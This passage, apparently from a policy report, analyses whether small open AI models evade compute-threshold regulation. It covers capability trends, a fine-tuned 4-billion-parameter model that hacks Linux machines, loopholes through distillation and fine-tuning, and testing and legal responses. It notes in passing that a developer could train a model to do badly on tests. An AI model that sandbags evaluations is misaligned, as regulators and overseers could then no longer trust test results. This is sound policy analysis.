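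Such a campaign can succeed only if the model's output works and the attacker can do everything else. Puri assumed, without testing, that models under 30 billion parameters were good enough. The simulated fraud also began with the attacker already in control of company email accounts, and gaining that control may be the hardest part. Puri argues that if models of this size aren't good enough yet, they probably soon will be, because the size needed keeps falling. This argument depends on the trend continuing.

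### From 70 billion to 7 billion in a year

If the size needed for a given score falls tenfold a year, a model that now needs 70 billion parameters will need

70 × 10^(−t) billion parameters after t years.

The number of parameters needed to match a given model's abilities halves every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, which fits on a laptop, would match a 70-billion-parameter model after about one year. Matching the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, with a model under 10 billion would take about 19 months.

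This projection is about matching today's 70-billion-parameter model, not the frontier. If that model is six months behind the frontier, the 7-billion model that matches it a year from now will be 18 months behind.

The result depends heavily on the rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied a related quantity, the price of reaching a given benchmark score. That price fell by a factor of five to ten a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, the paper attributes a factor of about three a year to better methods. For models with the lowest scores, the price fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

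| Yearly fall in size | Time from 70 billion to 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 5-fold | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 1.7-fold | 52 months |

A model's price is an imperfect guide to its size. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the cost of running a model but not the memory it needs, so prices can fall faster than total parameters. But a small model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering may cost more than its size suggests.

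The chemistry scores from Shanghai AI Lab give one direct check. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which came out eight months earlier. The size needed for that score therefore fell 2.9-fold, or about fivefold a year. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that tenfold a year is too fast for hazardous chemical knowledge.

Even if benchmark scores follow the projection, useful ability may not. Developers know which tests people will use to compare their models and can train on similar material. Puri acknowledges that many people suspect models of being tuned this way. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore match the older model's score but still be worse at a task that no benchmark covers, such as helping a confused novice.

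Stored knowledge is harder to compress than skill, since each parameter can hold only a few bits of information. In Epoch's data, a 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 74% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broader knowledge, in January 2025. By May, an 8-billion-parameter version had nearly matched both scores. In August, Hunyuan 4B, half that size, matched the science score but reached only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but a projection that keeps dividing model size by ten will eventually reach a limit, which for broad knowledge may be not far below 8 billion parameters.

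Errors also build up over long tasks, as they do in laboratory procedures. AISI's network attack has 32 steps, so small differences on each step become large ones overall:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 72% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

A model with a 98% chance of eventually getting past each step finishes the attack about half the time, while a model with a 90% chance almost never finishes, even though the two look similar on a benchmark of single steps. These chances include retries and are a simplification, since real steps vary in difficulty. The pattern fits AISI's finding that open models are further behind on the long attack than on short tasks. A small model that catches up on question tests could therefore remain well behind as an agent.

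### What narrow training and tools can make up

However, an attacker doesn't need a small model to be good at everything. Puri lists tools and agent software among the reasons that abilities spread to small models. In the hacking tests, the 4-billion-parameter model that Normann and colleagues trained to take over Linux machines succeeded more often within five steps than Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model released in April 2026. By that measure, the small model didn't lag behind the frontier model, whatever its general scores.

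Tools partly address each of the weaknesses. A search tool supplies facts that a small model can't store. A program that checks each result before the model continues can stop an error from spoiling later steps. Low running costs allow more attempts, and costs can differ widely even among big models. At list prices, one run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But extra attempts help only when failures are partly random, and V4-Pro still didn't get as far on average as Sonnet 4.5.

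Narrow training has limits. The trained Linux model mostly failed on the one machine with an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Someone also has to choose the task, find a way to check success automatically and pay for the training. Automatic checking is fairly easy when the task is taking over a practice machine, because a program can confirm the result, but much harder for laboratory work. Still, there is a commercial reason to expect more narrowly trained models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses' use of open models for repetitive tasks will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. Most will be harmless, but a model trained to test a company's defences can also attack them.

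Narrow abilities may therefore reach laptops one at a time and without warning, as soon as someone publishes a model trained for the task. General ability will probably arrive more gradually, a year or two behind the frontier if the 2025 scores are a fair guide. Someone tracking only the average lag would miss the narrow models. Testing each new small model on specific harmful tasks would provide the most useful early sign.

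## Whether compute thresholds miss risky small models

Several laws place extra duties on developers of AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Small models take much less computation to train than frontier models, so they fall below the thresholds that carry safety duties. Whether that is a gap in the law depends on which harms the thresholds are meant to prevent.

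### Where a model with 8 billion parameters falls

A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, the sum is

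6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP is at about 1/14 of the main threshold in EU law, 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1/139 of the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. To reach 10²⁵, its developer would have to train it on about 208 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹)). Nobody is likely to do that, because the same compute would produce a better model if the model had more parameters.

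A model can be far too big for a laptop and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it at about 111 billion parameters, so a model with 70 billion stays below, at 6.3 × 10²⁴. Mixture-of-experts models can be larger still, because only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token, so it would reach the threshold only after training on 72 trillion tokens.

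Models that need less compute also cost less to train. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in rented chips. At that price, training the 8-billion-parameter model costs about $500,000, not counting staff and failed experiments. Many companies and some universities could afford that, and a rule for models of this size would have to cover them all.

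### What each threshold triggers

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for treating a model as general-purpose. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 used the same threshold, with a lower one for biology, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

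| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Model with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline on general-purpose models | 10²³ | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | Below |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework and incident reports, mostly for large developers | Below |
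| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on security and safety tests | Below |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | The same reports | Above, but only if biological |

Training a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters uses about seven times as much compute as the European Union's lowest threshold, 10²³ floating-point operations. The European Commission chose that figure because it is typical for a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The duties at this level are light, and developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from the documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these duties have little to do with misuse.

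The AI Act also lets the Commission change the thresholds and designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This power may still miss dangerous small models, because a designated model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model that is excellent at taking over Linux machines and ordinary at everything else would hardly qualify on capability. The Commission has more discretion in judging impact, since the criteria include the number of users, but a model used by a few hundred criminals wouldn't stand out on that measure either.

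These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The final training run for Normann and colleagues' Linux model cost about $121, which buys roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price. If the original 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its compute would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 700 times what the final run used. Yet that run raised the model's success rate from 41% to 93%.

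The two American state laws, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The $46 million that Ubiquiti lost to fraud is less than a twentieth of that sum. Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore do little about fraud or harassment, because these laws require developers to look for catastrophic risks instead.

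### The case that thresholds miss the risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) gives the fullest criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the link between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number to track. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Aya 23 8B beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

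These examples compare numbers of parameters, whereas the laws count compute, which also depends on the amount of data. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes nearly twice as much compute, so a compute threshold would rank those two in the right order. Falcon is better evidence for Hooker, because its training on about 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with about a fifth of that compute beat it. Better data and methods can evidently outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but this example doesn't show whether they can outweigh the larger gap between an 8-billion-parameter model and the frontier.

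A training total also leaves out what happens after training. A model may reason at length before it answers, produce several answers and keep the best, or look things up with a search tool. Heim and Koessler cite research estimating that such improvements can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the upper figure is above the EU's threshold.

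That sum makes the small model look better than it should, because larger models improve in the same ways. Heim and Koessler note that some of these techniques work better on larger models. Similarly, in the Linux tests, a higher limit on steps helped DeepSeek V3.2 far more than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. The extra compute spent on answering is therefore a reason to distrust the threshold as a measure of what a model can do, but it doesn't show that small models catch up with large ones.

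In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher" and gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation as a way around a threshold, along with using more compute when the model answers, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could keep a student below 10²⁵ FLOP while making it nearly as capable as its teacher.

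EU law may close part of this gap. A recital in the AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute. Running a teacher model to generate text for a student should therefore count, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is far greater. Even the compute used to generate the text would be hard to check when the teacher is someone else's hosted model, and the student's developer has a reason not to mention the teacher. Fenwick notes that the Act can also classify a model by its capabilities, which could cover a student that nearly matches a frontier teacher.

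The American compute threshold for biology models covered a model of no obvious concern and missed one with relevant abilities. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold of 10²³ operations by a factor of six without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. Meanwhile, a language model with 7 billion parameters could work with protein sequences and still escape the rule, because such sequences did not make up most of its training data. Heim and Koessler, who defend general thresholds, were unsure whether one for biology made sense, partly because specialised tools need about 100 times less compute, so many more people can build them.

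Puri applies the criticism to simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Every model used was below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and ran on chips that US export controls don't cover. The simulations did not test whether the campaigns would work, so they can't show how much harm the law misses.

Image abuse is stronger evidence, because the harm is real and the models are known. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion say training took about 150,000 chip-hours on A100s. Heim and Koessler give that chip's top speed as 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training reached 30% of that speed, it used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is half the EU's lowest threshold and 1/200 of its main one. DeepNude was even smaller. It would also fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model at any level of compute, because the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow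 set of tasks and gives the example of a model that fills in missing parts of images.

### A filter for the largest harms

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. In their account, more compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to give it more abilities, which tend to make it riskier. Each of these three links is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.73 (0.9³). They therefore defend compute as a first filter for picking out models to study more closely, but not as a way to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

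Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, early enough to be useful. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Developers also can't easily cheat, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas they could deliberately lower a benchmark score without weakening the model. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users. Smaller platforms can still host illegal material, which other rules cover.

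Heim and Koessler apply the same reasoning to AI. They want rules on copyright and privacy to cover all general-purpose models, and rules on discrimination to depend on how people use a system. They don't want criminal law or liability for damage to depend on compute. Fraud and harassment are already illegal whichever model writes the message, so on this view a 10²⁵ threshold doesn't need to catch them.

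Later defenders make narrower claims. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that compute thresholds are an imperfect filter but defends them because regulators can easily use them to identify models in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

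If new dangers appear in the largest models first, a high threshold also gives some protection against small models. The frontier model's developer has to test it, and the results give early warning of what a laptop model might do a year or two later. This is probably the best answer to the claim that thresholds ignore small models, but it has two weaknesses. First, nobody has to act on the warning, since the developer of the later, smaller model has no duty to test it. Second, narrow training can give a small model a dangerous ability before larger models have it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after training were unlikely to let a model match others trained with vastly more compute. But on one task, taking over Linux machines within five steps, the specially trained 4-billion-parameter model has since beaten Claude Opus 4.7.

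The defence is therefore a better answer to Puri on fraud and harassment than on hacking, where a small model could in principle contribute to damage on the scale these laws are meant to address. This weakness grows over time if the threshold stays fixed. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 7.2 × 10²³, the total for the 8-billion-parameter model, after about 2.4 years. Broad knowledge may take longer to reach small models, which lack the room to store it.

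### What a lower threshold would catch

The simplest way to catch smaller models is to lower the compute threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP very cautious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP could create unnecessary burdens. That threshold would still miss the 8-billion-parameter model.

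Puri wants more attention paid to small models but argues against simply lowering the compute threshold, because that would hamper ordinary work. Puri estimated the computation in five legitimate workloads and concluded that each needs more than any of the simulated campaigns. The table lists computation in TFLOP (trillions of FLOP).

| Workload | Puri's estimate (TFLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls in a 20-person call centre for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
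| Checking a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of automated driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

The conclusion overstates the result. One simulated campaign posts 50,000 to 100,000 messages of 50 to 100 tokens each, using models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the campaign needs between

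2 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁶) = 10¹⁶ FLOP

and

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or 10,000 to 600,000 TFLOP. That is more than the call centre or the email filter, and it overlaps with the driving and protein figures. Still, overlap is enough for Puri's practical point. A regulator who looked only at computation couldn't tell a disinformation campaign from a biology laboratory.

The comparison also uses the compute needed to run models, while the thresholds in these laws count the compute used to train them. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes about a million times as much compute as running the largest version of the simulated campaign. Puri's figures are therefore a good argument against limiting access to chips to stop such campaigns, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if the EU lowered its threshold from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²³.

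The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the European guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that were possibly above it. If the full duties for systemic risk had applied from that level, regulators would have had up to 327 sets of tests and incident plans to read. Most would have concerned models with no special ability to do harm, and the first Stable Diffusion would still have been below the threshold. Puri's conclusion that lowering thresholds would mostly burden legitimate work is therefore probably right for training too, though for a different reason.

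Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself, for instance by covering a top percentage of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Using a percentage would keep the threshold from going out of date. If it ranked models by compute, though, it would exclude small models by design. Risky small models could then be identified only through the index, which requires testing what each model can do.

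### Tests and reviews before release

Testing a model's abilities measures the risk more directly than counting the operations used to train it, but Puri notes that good tests take expertise and go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. Anterola and colleagues found that frontier companies' thresholds for dangerous abilities often can't be compared or checked, partly because the companies rely on private tests. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking compared attackers who have generative AI with attackers who don't. OpenAI's threshold described what the model can do without naming a baseline, and Anthropic's policy no longer had a hacking threshold. Without a baseline, a test can't show whether a model helps attackers do more than they could without it.

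Small models are at least cheap to test. At the rate Normann and colleagues measured for their trained model, all 120 Linux runs cost about 22 cents, so a public institute could run that test on every popular small model in the week it comes out. The institute would also have to train each model on the task first, or it would miss what someone else could make the model do with a little cheap training. This training takes skilled staff, and testers can do it only for the harms they choose to look for.

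A test also covers only part of the harm. Anterola and colleagues break it down as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Most tests measure the middle term, but a small model may matter for fraud mainly through the first. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public hosted model and can be higher for open weights, because people can copy and alter them. Including this factor is reasonable, but nobody has measured it, and the team describes its values as illustrative.

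Developers can't withdraw open weights after release, which is a strong reason to act beforehand. Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, propose a framework in which developers consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it enables and how well society could cope. Its warning levels are lower than those for hosted models because developers lack control over open models after release. But the framework covers only open models close to the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else, so a model with 8 billion parameters would normally fall outside it. Z.ai has an interest in the outcome because it makes the GLM models that such reviews would cover.

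Most small models would add almost no risk beyond that of models already available, so reviewing the marginal risk of every release wouldn't help much. The review matters for the first small model to reach a new level on a harmful task, such as the first to break into networks reliably. Identifying that model requires a shared record of what existing small models can do, which cheap, regular testing could supply. Developers of unremarkable models could then skip the review, which would remove most of the burden that makes lower compute thresholds unattractive.

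### Laws against the act and defences at the target

A law can also apply regardless of a model's size. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, neither of which mentions parameters or compute. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Using a system for these purposes is illegal even if the system has a lawful purpose. A provider breaks the law by supplying a system intended for these purposes, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce without significant technical changes.

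This fits the evidence on image abuse much better than any threshold. It reaches the websites and apps that many offenders use instead of running a model themselves, and those services are visible because they need customers. Open models are harder to cover. A small add-on file can make a general image model depict a particular person, and courts may have to decide whether adding one is a "significant technical modification". The regulation's recitals say that corrective measures should take account of how a provider releases a system, including as open source. A provider who can't recall copies can hardly fix them, which is a reason to remove the relevant material from the data before training.

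Someone who makes images at home and shows nobody will probably never be prosecuted under this law, but most of the harm begins when offenders share the images, which leaves evidence the police can trace. Fraud and hacking have been crimes for decades, and the usual difficulty is finding the offenders, who are often abroad. Punishment after a chemical attack comes too late to be the main protection. Laws against harmful acts are therefore most useful where each harm is limited and the offender leaves evidence.

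Defences at the point of harm work without tracing anyone or knowing which model was involved. In the German phishing trial, personalised emails from open models got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. If successful frauds rose in the same proportion, a bank check that stopped half of the fraudulent payments would more than cancel the increase (1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9). The check would work equally well against emails written by a frontier model or a person. It wouldn't offset a model that let criminals send ten times as many emails, so defenders also need filters that recognise mass campaigns.

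Some technical defences fail against open models in particular. Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or images. Content filters have trouble detecting fraud on any model because, as Puri notes, the script for a fraudulent call can look much like one for ordinary telemarketing.

Puri also recommends protecting the materials and data that attackers need, training the public to recognise deception and improving the reporting of incidents. These measures cost money, and Puri cites surveys in which organisations say they lack the resources to deal with AI threats. Some attacks are also harder to defend against than others. A company with enough staff can install a software fix within hours, but producing and distributing a vaccine may take far longer than releasing a pathogen. For chemical and biological attacks, the most promising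 controls are therefore on materials and laboratory access, which no model can supply, whatever its size.
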